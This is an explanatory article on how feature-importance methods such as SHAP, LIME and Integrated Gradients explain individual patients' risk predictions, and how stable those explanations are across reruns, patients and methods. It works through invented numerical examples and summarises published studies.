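# Feature-importance explanations for individual patients and how reliable they are from one patient to the next

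## What a feature-importance explanation tells a clinician about one patient

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's measurements and returns a risk, such as the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Many current models combine hundreds of decision trees or several layers of a neural network, and nobody can tell from that structure why one patient scored high and another low. The usual remedy is a feature-importance explanation, in which a second program probes the finished model and gives each measurement, or *feature*, a number for how much it raised or lowered this patient's score.

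In an invented example, a model puts the risk of dying in hospital at 40% for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared with an average of 15% over a reference group. The explanation attributes +12 percentage points to lactate (a blood acid that rises when tissues run short of oxygen), +8 to age, +4 to creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear), +2 to urine output and −1 to platelet count. These contributions add up to 25 points, the difference between 15% and 40%. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar example with an average risk of 10%, a patient at 15%, and contributions of +2 from age, +4 from blood pressure and −1 from current medication.

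Contributions add up like this under SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to a prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple linear model to the predictive model's outputs on artificial variations of one patient's data, and its contributions need not add up.

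The units also vary. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* shows a real patient whose score rises from a baseline of −2.582 to 3.042 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of dying, which means the probability rises from about 7% to about 95%. The patient's other chronic illnesses contribute +0.50. That number has no single equivalent in percentage points, because adding half a unit at the baseline raises the risk from 7% to 11%, while the last half unit before the final score raises it by less than 3 points.

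The explanation describes only how the model calculated its prediction. For this record, the model predicted 40% instead of 15%, and lactate accounts for the largest share of the difference. The list doesn't show what made the patient ill or what would happen if a doctor changed one of the numbers.

Creatinine shows how wrong it can be to assume that changing a feature in a patient would change their risk as it changes the model's prediction. In the model from *Application of machine learning prediction models for in-hospital mortality*, for patients with sepsis and diabetes, higher creatinine raised the predicted risk of death, as most clinicians would expect. In *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled patients whose kidney failure was severe enough to need continuous dialysis. Higher creatinine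 lowered their predicted risk. Median creatinine was 3.1 mg/dL among survivors and 2.6 among those who died. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a low value in someone that ill may reflect muscle wasting. Whatever the reason, clinicians would not treat a dialysis patient by raising their creatinine.

Clinicians are even more likely to make the same mistake when the feature is a drug. *A machine learning model for predicting short-term in-hospital mortality* (He, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied patients with both a heart attack and chronic lung disease. In its model, the absence of a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart) raised the predicted risk of death. About 84% of survivors had been taking one, against 53% of those who died. This doesn't show that prescribing one now would help, because the feature records medication from before the patient reached hospital or intensive care, and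 doctors may well have withheld the drug from the frailest patients. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) explains that SHAP measures contributions to predictions, and that a feature can contribute through association, confounding or a fault in the data.

Published work sometimes treats feature attributions as evidence for a diagnosis. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* takes the top features for two patients, breathing rate and oxygen saturation for one and blood pressure and temperature for the other, and concludes that the first was heading for respiratory failure and the second for something like sepsis. These conclusions may be right, but a doctor would have to draw them from the vital signs themselves, because the attributions only show which vital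 signs influenced the alert.

### One patient and the whole cohort

An *instance* is one input to the model, here one patient's record at one time. The same patient's record tomorrow morning is a new instance. An explanation method gives each feature of an instance a signed number, called an *attribution*, and the full set of attributions is the explanation. A model *f* turns the record *x* into a prediction *f(x)*, and the explanation is a list α(*x*) = (α₁, …, αₙ) with one attribution for each of the *n* features.

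Because α depends on *x*, this is *local* importance. *Global* importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole group, and analysts commonly compute it by averaging the absolute values of the attributions over many patients. The early-warning system in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* offers both views. For one patient with a sepsis score of 76.2%, the local view ranked fast breathing, a fast pulse and low plasma albumin highest.

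A feature's importance for one patient can differ greatly from its global importance. Suppose a feature adds 20 points to the risk of ten patients and nothing to that of the other 990. Its global importance is only 0.2 points, near the bottom of a feature-importance chart, but it may be the main reason for those ten patients' scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with low average importance can be critical in a subgroup.

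### Two claims about stability

If someone reruns the explanation for the sepsis patient a hundred times and gets lactate, age and creatinine in that order every time, that is good evidence that the explanation is stable for this patient. It is very weak evidence that the method gives stable explanations for the patients who will receive them. A thousand more reruns would strengthen the evidence only for the first claim, because the sample would still contain one patient.

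There is a simple reason why patients differ. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each attribution as a distribution over repeated runs and ask how far the distributions of two features overlap. Their distance *d* is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread σ and centres Δ apart,

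*d* = (2Φ(*z*) − 1) / Φ(*z*), with *z* = Δ / 2σ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put the run-to-run spread at 1 percentage point. Age and creatinine lie 4 points apart in the invented patient, which gives *d* ≈ 0.98, and their order is safe. In another patient, with the same model, method and noise, the two features might lie half a point apart. Then *d* ≈ 0.33, and their order will change from run to run.

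Conti and colleagues then count, for each patient, how many places from the top of the ranking stay clearly separated. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 patients from a heart disease dataset. When the model being explained was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of patients, and LIME did better for the other 13. Someone who tested only one of those 13 would have picked LIME, the wrong method for the majority.

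The second claim is therefore about a distribution over patients, and an average may not show its shape. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines instability for one patient as the probability that two runs differ by more than a set threshold, then averages this over patients. An average of 10% could mean that every patient has a 10% chance of a changed explanation, or that one patient in ten gets a changed explanation every time and the rest never do. A later section covers how many patients a test needs to tell these cases apart.

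Advice to test stability often leaves room for confusion between feature rankings for the cohort and those for one patient. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating SHAP over 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) or several random seeds and comparing the feature rankings. A team that compares only cohort rankings has not tested either of the two claims above.

### Four things a test can vary

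"Stable" also needs a completion: stable when *what* changes? Studies vary one of four things.

| Kind of stability | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun stability | The run, with its random draws | Patient, model, method |
| Neighbour stability | The patient's record, by a little | Model, method |
| Retraining stability | The trained model | Patient, method |
| Method agreement | The explanation method | Patient, model |

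A disagreement means something different in each row. The patient and the model don't change between reruns, so any difference comes from the explanation procedure. The model may treat two near-identical patients differently, for example if they fall on either side of a threshold in a decision tree, and then their explanations should differ. Conti and colleagues report this objection to tests that assume a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Explanations should also differ if a retrained model has learned to rely on other features. LIME and SHAP compute different quantities, so they can disagree even when each is correct.

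Results in one row do not apply to other rows, or even to other methods in the same row. *Position* (2026), which studied image models for lung disease, found that changing the explanation method lowered the stability score from 0.774 to 0.606 for pneumonia, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 for lung opacity. It concludes that stability depends on both the model and the method, so testing with a single method cannot establish that the model's explanations are stable in general.

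*Faithfulness*, which is how correctly an explanation describes what the model did, is separate from all four. A program that printed "lactate first, age second" for every patient would pass every test based on reruns, neighbouring patients or retraining, even though it described no model. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) scored faithfulness and stability separately for eight methods on models that read electrocardiograms. Grad-CAM, which projects a network's last coarse layer back onto the image, had a median faithfulness of 0.003 at both of two clinic visits, which were several years apart and had different participants. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network, failed on stability instead, with medians of 0.006 and 0.010 at the two visits.

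An explanation can also be faithful to a model that is medically wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma because those patients had received more aggressive care. A faithful explanation of that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk.

Many studies measure stability partly because they can do so without knowing the true importances. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that these are usually unavailable for the models people want explained, whereas anyone can compare two explanations with each other. Such comparisons can reveal some unfaithful explanations, because if two runs estimate the same quantity and give creatinine opposite signs, at least one of them is wrong. Two runs that agree may still both be wrong. Even these tests were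 far from routine when *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) reviewed 89 publications and found that quantitative evaluation of explanation methods was not common practice.

### Measuring how far two explanations agree

Suppose three runs on the sepsis patient gave these contributions, in percentage points. Each column adds up to 25.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
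|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +12 | +13 | +20 |
| Age | +8 | +8 | +3 |
| Creatinine | +4 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Urine output | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| Platelet count | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

A *sign flip* occurs when a feature goes from raising the predicted risk to lowering it, or the reverse. Between runs 1 and 2, creatinine and platelet count both flip. The creatinine flip is the one a clinician would notice, since creatinine was third on the first list.

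*Euclidean distance* is the square root of the summed squared differences. From run 1 to run 2 the differences are 1, 0, −6, 3 and 2. Their squares add up to 50, so the distance is about 7.1 points. The distance is in the same units as the attributions, which makes it awkward for comparing methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable.

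*Rank correlation* compares the order of the features and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version, with *n* features and a difference *D* between a feature's two ranks, is 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties. When the features are ranked by absolute size, only creatinine and urine output change places between runs 1 and 2, so Σ*D*² = 2 and the correlation is 0.9, even though two signs flip. Ranking the signed values instead gives 0.7, so a study has to state which ranking it used.

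*Top-k overlap* compares only the *k* most important features. The top three are lactate, age and creatinine in run 1, and lactate, age and urine output in run 2. The runs share two of the four features that appear on either list, so the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. Krishna and colleagues divide by *k* instead and would report 2/3. Their *sign agreement*, the share of the top *k* that appears on both lists with the same sign, is also 2/3. These measures don't reflect the change in creatinine's sign because creatinine is not in run 2's top three.

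Run 3 shows why the choice of measure matters. It has the same top three features as run 1, no sign flips and a rank correlation of 1, yet its Euclidean distance from run 1 is 9.8, larger than run 2's. A clinician who reads the list from the top would call run 3 the same explanation as run 1 and run 2 a different one. The interviews are consistent with this, though the interviewees worked in technology and finance. Of the 25, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and 19 treated a mismatch in signs as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues also caution that two explanations can be a small distance apart and still have different top features.

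The choice of disagreement measure can also change a study's broader findings. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) tested whether the explanation methods that disagree most on one trained model also disagree most on another. The rankings from the two models correlated at about 0.8 or more on some datasets when disagreement was measured by Euclidean distance, but at about 0.65 when it was measured over the top features.

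Overlap scores also need to be corrected for chance. With five features, two randomly chosen top-three lists have an average Jaccard index of 0.46, so the 0.5 between runs 1 and 2 is hardly better than chance. With fifty features, the average is about 0.04, and 0.5 would be strong agreement. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 for any pair of methods.

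## How the importance values for one patient are computed

An attribution compares the model's prediction for a patient's full record with the predictions it would make without some of the measurements. Most models cannot run with a measurement missing, so the explanation program substitutes another value and reruns the model. Methods differ in the values they substitute and in how they turn the resulting predictions into one number per feature. Some draw the substitutes at random, so two runs for the same patient can give different results.

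### The Shapley value by hand

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from three features, lactate (L), age (A) and creatinine (C), and gives one patient a risk of 40%. The table shows the average prediction when the program keeps only some of the patient's values and takes the rest from *background data*, a set of reference patients. All the numbers are invented.

| Known features | None | L | A | C | L, A | L, C | A, C | All |
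|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | 10 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 16 | 40 |

The effect of lactate depends on when the program reveals it. If lactate comes first, the predicted risk rises 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it comes last, the risk rises 24 points, from 16% to 40%, because lactate has a larger effect in this model when the model also has the patient's age and creatinine. The Shapley value for lactate is the average of its effects over every possible order.

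| Order of revealing | Lactate | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, C | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| L, C, A | +10 | +12 | +8 |
| A, L, C | +16 | +4 | +10 |
| A, C, L | +24 | +4 | +2 |
| C, L, A | +16 | +12 | +2 |
| C, A, L | +24 | +4 | +2 |
| **Average** | **+16.7** | **+7.7** | **+5.7** |

Each row adds up to 30 points, the distance from 10% to 40%, so the unrounded averages do too.

With more features it is easier to group the orders by which features come before the one of interest. Write *v*(*S*) for the average prediction when the program knows only the features in the set *S*. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

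αᵢ = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)], with *w*(*S*) = *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!,

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*, and *s* is the number of features in *S*. The weight *w*(*S*) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For lactate this gives ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 16 + ⅙ × 16 + ⅓ × 24 = 16.7, as before.

A uniqueness theorem supports the choice of this particular average. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered explanations that add up one number per known feature. They required the full sum to equal the prediction and a missing feature to get zero. They also required that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known. Only the Shapley values meet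 all three conditions. But the theorem takes the table of *v*(*S*) as given. It does not determine how to fill in that table, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

The sum also holds only for the complete record. For a patient with known age and creatinine but unknown lactate, the attributions imply a risk of 10 + 7.7 + 5.7, or about 23%, but the model predicts 16%. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary diabetic patient. A system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three positive tests. A doctor would expect 2 units for a patient without the third finding, but the system might well recommend 3. They prove that no explanation simpler than the model can avoid this in general while still matching every prediction.

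### Changing the background patients

Now suppose the hospital replaces the background data with data from sicker patients, perhaps those in its intensive care unit. The patient and the model stay the same.

| Known features | None | L | A | C | L, A | L, C | A, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | 25 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 35 | 31 | 37 | 40 |

The same formula gives lactate 2.3, age 8.3 and creatinine 4.3, which add up to 15 before rounding. Lactate drops from first to last because many of the sicker patients also have high lactate, so swapping in this patient's value hardly changes the prediction. The patient's age still stands out. These numbers are also invented, but the formula allows such a reversal in real data.

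Both lists are correct. The first explains why the patient's risk is higher than that of the original reference group, and the second why it is higher than that of intensive care patients. A clinician who sees only "age +8.3" can't tell which group the patient is being compared with.

A patient's attributions can depend heavily on the reference group, as the heart disease example in the primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues shows. One patient's attributions add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which the primer describes as a risk about 36% below average. Those two figures imply an average of about 53% and a prediction of about 33%. The patient looks low-risk because the reference group's average is high. Against a group with an average risk of 10%, the attributions for the same prediction would add up to about +23 percentage points.

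Programs often use a random sample of the training patients as background data. The attributions vary by chance from one sample to another, and a larger sample reduces that variation. Choosing a different population changes the quantity being estimated, so the two sets of attributions will not agree however large the samples are. Hwang and colleagues treat K-means, a common shortcut, as a change of population. It replaces the training records with a small number of cluster centres, which need not match any real record. The resulting attributions are steadier, but they are for a compressed version of the population.

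### Correlated laboratory values

A background patient's values can also be implausible alongside those the program has kept. Creatinine and urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear, usually rise together. If the program keeps a creatinine of 6 mg/dL but takes the urea value from someone with healthy kidneys, the combination is unlikely to occur in a real patient, and the model's training data may have contained nothing similar.

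This is *independent* filling: the program draws the absent values without regard to the known ones. With *conditional* filling it draws them from patients who resemble this one on the known features, so a high creatinine would come with a high urea. Sarpong and Commey write the two as

independent: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(patient's values for *S*, background values for the rest)

conditional: *v*(*S*) = average of *f*(*X*) among patients *X* who share this patient's values for *S*

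and note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent of one another.

An extreme invented case makes the difference plain. Half the background patients have high creatinine and high urea, and the other half have neither. Model 1 predicts a risk of 10%, plus 20 points if creatinine is high, and ignores urea. Model 2 adds 10 points for high creatinine and 10 for high urea. For every patient in this population the two models make identical predictions, 30% or 10%, with an average of 20%. A patient with both values high gets these attributions:

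| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Creatinine +10, urea 0 | Creatinine +5, urea +5 |
| Model 2 | Creatinine +5, urea +5 | Creatinine +5, urea +5 |

Independent filling correctly shows that Model 1 doesn't use urea. Conditional filling gives urea half the credit, because the patient's creatinine, and therefore the prediction, can be worked out from their urea. But independent filling gives different explanations for two models that make the same prediction for every real patient. The explanations differ only because it runs the models on combinations of urea and creatinine that no real patient has. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that such combinations could produce artefacts in the attributions.

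Independent filling is the better choice for someone who wants to know which measurements the model used, provided they accept that some of the answer comes from the model's behaviour on implausible records. Conditional filling suits someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction, but it is harder to compute because the program has to estimate how the absent features behave given each set of known ones, and those estimates have errors. *shapr* (2025) presents R and Python software for conditional filling.

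Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, normally fills in absent features as if they were independent of the others, so with correlated laboratory values its output can differ from SHAP values as first defined. Padmanabhan and colleagues list as a limitation that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions. This wording is easy to misread, because the Shapley formula does handle interactions inside the model, such as the one between lactate and the other features above. The independence assumption applies only when the program fills in absent values.

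### Kernel SHAP

Three features have eight subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Kernel SHAP works with any model and estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets. For each sampled subset it keeps the patient's values for those features, fills in the others from each background patient in turn, runs the model on all the resulting records and averages the predictions. It then fits a linear model to those averages by choosing the α values that minimise

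Σ *k*(*s*) × [*v*(*S*) − α₀ − (sum of αᵢ for the features in *S*)]².

The weight for a subset of *s* features is *k*(*s*) = (*n* − 1) / (*N* × *s* × (*n* − *s*)), where *N* is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so the fit must match both exactly. This makes α₀ the average background prediction, and the attributions sum to the difference between α₀ and the patient's prediction. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that these are the weights that give Shapley values, and that other weights give other recognisable quantities.

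With three features, as for the first worked patient, the regression gives the same weight to all six subsets between the empty and the full one. The subset {L} raises the risk by 10 points, which suggests an importance value of 10 for lactate. The subset {A, C} leaves 24 of the 30 points for lactate, which suggests 24. The midpoint is 17. In the same way, age gets 8, halfway between 4 and 12, and creatinine gets 6, halfway between 2 and 10. These add up to 31, one point too many, so the regression subtracts a third of a point from each, which gives 16.7, 7.7 and 5.7.

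The importance values can change when a run misses some subsets. A run that drew only the three single features, equally often, would return 14.7 for lactate, 8.7 for age and 6.7 for creatinine. A run that drew only the three pairs would return 18.7, 6.7 and 4.7. Both sets add up to 30 before rounding, so a correct total doesn't mean that the individual values are accurate.

The sampling favours very small and very large subsets. With 16 features, a subset with one feature has 3,432 times the weight of a subset with eight. There are many more subsets of eight, but their total weight is still less than a quarter of that of the single-feature subsets.

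The random choice of background rows is the other source of variation. If predicted risks in the reference population have a standard deviation of 15 points, the starting value α₀, averaged over 100 randomly chosen patients, has a standard error of 1.5 points. The other entries in the table of *v*(*S*) have similar errors, except the last, which uses the patient's full record and so needs no background values.

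Using more background rows and subsets takes longer. With 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets, explaining one patient requires over 100,000 model predictions. Hwang and colleagues used those settings on a credit dataset with ten features, and 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so the explanations covered all of them and the background sample was the main source of randomness. For a dataset with 16 features, 1,024 subsets covered fewer than 2% of the total.

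Fixing the random seed, the number that makes a program's random draws repeatable, may not remove this variation. Hwang and colleagues found that setting the seed for Kernel SHAP's subset sampling had no effect when the program drew only some of the subsets. A later section covers how much SHAP explanations change between reruns.

### TreeSHAP

Many clinical risk models consist of decision trees, and for these TreeSHAP avoids the need to sample subsets. In a tree, a record follows one branch at each split until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The algorithm tracks all the subsets together as it moves through the branches. For *T* trees with *L* leaves each and a depth of *D*, Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to *T* × *L* × *D*². A model with 200 trees of depth 5 and 32 leaves would need on the order of 160,000 steps, even with thirty features.

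TreeSHAP offers two rules for handling unknown features, and its importance values are exact only for the rule chosen. Under the *path-dependent* rule, when TreeSHAP reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. The *interventional* rule fills in the unknown features with values from background patients, regardless of the values of the known features.

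For example, a tree with one split, on lactate, might predict a risk of 30% above the threshold and 8% below it. If 30% of training patients were above the threshold, the average prediction under the path-dependent rule is 14.6%, and a patient with high lactate gets a lactate attribution of +15.4 percentage points. Under the interventional rule, with an intensive care background in which 60% of patients are above the threshold, the average is 21.2% and the attribution is +8.8 points. In this tree, the attributions differ only because the reference patients differ. In larger trees with correlated features, the two rules can disagree even when both use the training patients.

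TreeSHAP is deterministic once the model, the rule and any background rows are fixed, so rerunning it for the same patient gives the same explanation every time. This is not evidence that similar patients would get similar explanations, or that a patient's explanation would stay similar if the model were retrained.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described LIME for text and images. The version for tabular data differs in several ways. Its default settings, analysed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), work as follows for continuous features.

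1. *Discretise.* The program splits each feature at its quartiles in the training data, which gives four ranges with about a quarter of the patients in each. A creatinine of 3.1 might become "above 1.7".
2. *Perturb.* It creates 5,000 artificial patients. For each feature separately, it picks one of the four ranges with equal probability, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range.
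3. *Query.* It runs the predictive model on every artificial patient and records the predicted risk.
4. *Weight.* It gives each artificial patient a weight that falls with the number of features lying in a different range from the real patient's.
5. *Fit.* It fits a linear model to the predictions. The inputs are ones and zeros that record, for each feature, whether the artificial patient is in the same range as the real one. The coefficients are the attributions.

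Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model *g*, out of a family *G* such as linear models, that solves

minimise over *g* in *G*: 𝓛(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), with 𝓛 = Σ πₓ(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

Here *z* is an artificial patient, *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros, and πₓ(*z*) is its weight. The first term measures how badly *g* reproduces the model's predictions, and Ω penalises complexity. In the original method, Ω rules out any explanation with more than *K* features. The program meets that limit by choosing *K* features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, then refitting on only those features. Garreau and von Luxburg skipped the selection step and kept every feature.

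With LIME's default settings for tabular data, most of the artificial patients do not resemble the real one, although the word "local" in its full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, suggests that they do. The program draws them the same way for every patient. With five features, only one in 1,024 falls in the patient's range on all of them, or about five of the 5,000. With ten features, about one in a million does. The weights do little to correct this. If there are *n* features, an artificial patient with *m* of them in other ranges has the weight exp(−*m* / (1.5*n*)), so one that differs on every feature still counts 51% as much as a perfect match, however many features there are.

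The resulting coefficients therefore describe broad averages. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of artificial patients grows. When the weights are nearly equal, the coefficient for creatinine is the average prediction for artificial patients in this patient's creatinine range minus the average for those in the other three ranges. For linear models, this is true for any weights.

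As a result, two patients with nearly identical values can get very different importance values if they fall on either side of a range boundary. Suppose a linear model adds 5 percentage points of risk per mg/dL of creatinine, the average artificial values in the four ranges are 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 3.2, and the boundary between the top two ranges is 1.7. A patient at 1.71 is in the top range, whose average is 2.27 above the average of the other three, so creatinine gets +11.3 points. A patient at 1.69 is in the third range, whose average is 0.27 below the average of the others, so creatinine gets −1.3 points. The two predictions differ by only 0.1 of a point. For a linear model with independent filling, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the background mean. With a background mean of 1.5, the SHAP values for these two patients are +1.05 and +0.95 points.

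LIME also treats all values within a range as the same. Patients with creatinine of 1.8 and 9 get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if their other features fall in the same ranges. If the model gives them very different risks, the coefficients can't add up to the model's prediction for both.

The importance values also depend on the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, for an instance near the middle of evenly spread data. When they divided each feature into four ranges, the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five ranges nearly all of them vanished, although the model still used every feature. In a second experiment, on wine data, they changed the width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and one coefficient changed sign. They consider the default width reasonable and advise against small values.

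LIME draws new artificial patients on each run, even with the same settings, so the importance values can change. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the proximity weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but weights that vary only between 0.51 and 1 can offer little protection in tabular data. Drawing more artificial patients helps because the coefficients then settle towards fixed values.

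Kernel SHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model to predictions for altered versions of the patient's record. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's heuristic weights do not produce Shapley values. For tabular data, LIME also groups values into quartile ranges, while Kernel SHAP uses the patient's exact values.

### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow another approach, because a program can calculate their *gradient*, the rate at which the prediction changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the patient's own values is a poor guide to importance. If predicted risk rises with lactate and then levels off, a patient in the flat range has a gradient of zero for lactate, even though their high lactate greatly increased their predicted risk.

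Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, solves this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a *baseline* record *x*′ to the patient's record *x*:

αᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at *x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)] d*t*.

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the record changes from the baseline to the patient's own. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the two predictions. The integral is approximated with a finite number of steps, which usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The method doesn't suit standard decision trees, because their predictions change in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

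Sarpong and Commey show how much the importance values depend on the baseline, using the function *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and an input where both features equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their own comparison, as with the two groups of background patients.

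For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, which should produce a score near zero. Patient records have no obvious equivalent. A record of zeros would describe someone whose blood pressure and creatinine are both zero. If the developers have rescaled every feature to have a mean of zero, the same record describes the average patient, who may be 55% male and 30% diabetic. Using a healthy adult instead would make more of the sepsis patient's measurements look important. The straight line can also pass through impossible records, such as a patient halfway between being on dialysis and not.

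Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. The Shapley calculation raises one feature at a time, and the output changes only when the last feature is raised. Each feature is last in half the orders, so each gets ½. They acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

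### Choices and sources of randomness

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want studies to report the assumptions they made. The table lists the main choices for the versions described here and what can change between runs on the same model and patient.

| Method | Works with | What replaces the patient's values | Other choices | What can vary between reruns |
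|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any model | Values from background patients, usually filled independently | Number of subsets and background rows | Sampled subsets and background rows |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Tree models | Both branches, weighted by shares of training patients | None of comparable importance | Nothing |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Tree models | Values from background patients, filled independently | Number of background rows | Background rows, if the program redraws them |
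| LIME | Any model | Random values from quartile ranges, drawn separately for each feature | Number of ranges, artificial patients and features kept; how fast the weights fall | Artificial patients, and through them the features kept |
| Integrated Gradients | Models with usable gradients, mainly neural networks | Points on a line from the baseline to the patient | Baseline record; number of steps | Nothing, unless the program draws baselines at random |

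## Repeating LIME a hundred times for each breast cancer patient

LIME samples at random, so its attributions can change between reruns. *Machine Learning Explainability in Breast Cancer Survival* (Jansen, Geleijnse and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how often this happens, used Netherlands Cancer Registry records of 46,284 patients. They had surgery between 2005 and 2008, or soon after, for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The researchers kept the six of 31 features with the best median rank across 21 selection methods, then compared six kinds of model for predicting ten-year survival. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, did best, with an area under the curve of 0.78. This means that if one survivor and one patient who died are picked at random, the model predicts a better outlook for the survivor 78% of the time.

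The researchers ran LIME 100 times on each of the roughly 9,250 patients in the test set, which was 20% of the data. A feature counted as consistent for a patient only if its attribution had the same sign in all 100 runs. The table also shows how often LIME and SHAP gave a feature the same sign.

| Feature | Same sign in all 100 LIME runs | Same sign from LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | over 98% of patients | 97.5% of patients |
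| Stage | over 98% | 99.6% |
| Grade | over 98% | 99.9% |
| Share of removed lymph nodes that contained cancer | 74% | 95.9% |
| Tumour size | 55% | 91.9% |
| Number of lymph nodes removed | 8% | 87.8% |

LIME appeared stable for age but not for the number of nodes removed, so a researcher who checked only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on the choice of feature. The average over the six features, about 72%, is close to the result for only one of them.

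Reporting on only one patient could have been just as misleading. Whether the sign for tumour size appeared consistent would have depended on which patient was chosen, because it was consistent for 55% of patients and inconsistent for 45%. Only 8% of patients had a consistent sign for nodes removed, so at most 8% had consistent signs for all six features. For at least 92% of patients, some feature counted towards survival in one run and towards death in another.

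### One flip in a hundred runs

A feature counted as inconsistent for a patient if its sign flipped even once. If the less common sign has probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* runs do not all agree is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of the less common sign on one run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

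The study's percentages depend on the number of runs as well as on LIME. If every patient had a 1% chance of a flip on each run, about 63% of them would count as inconsistent after 100 runs, but only about 10% after ten.

These results also don't show how often the sign flips. If every patient had a 2.5% chance of getting the less common sign on each run, about 8% of patients would keep the same sign in all 100 runs, and a clinician who ran LIME once would see the usual sign 97.5% of the time. The result would also be about 8% if 92% of patients got a random sign on every run and the rest always got the same sign.

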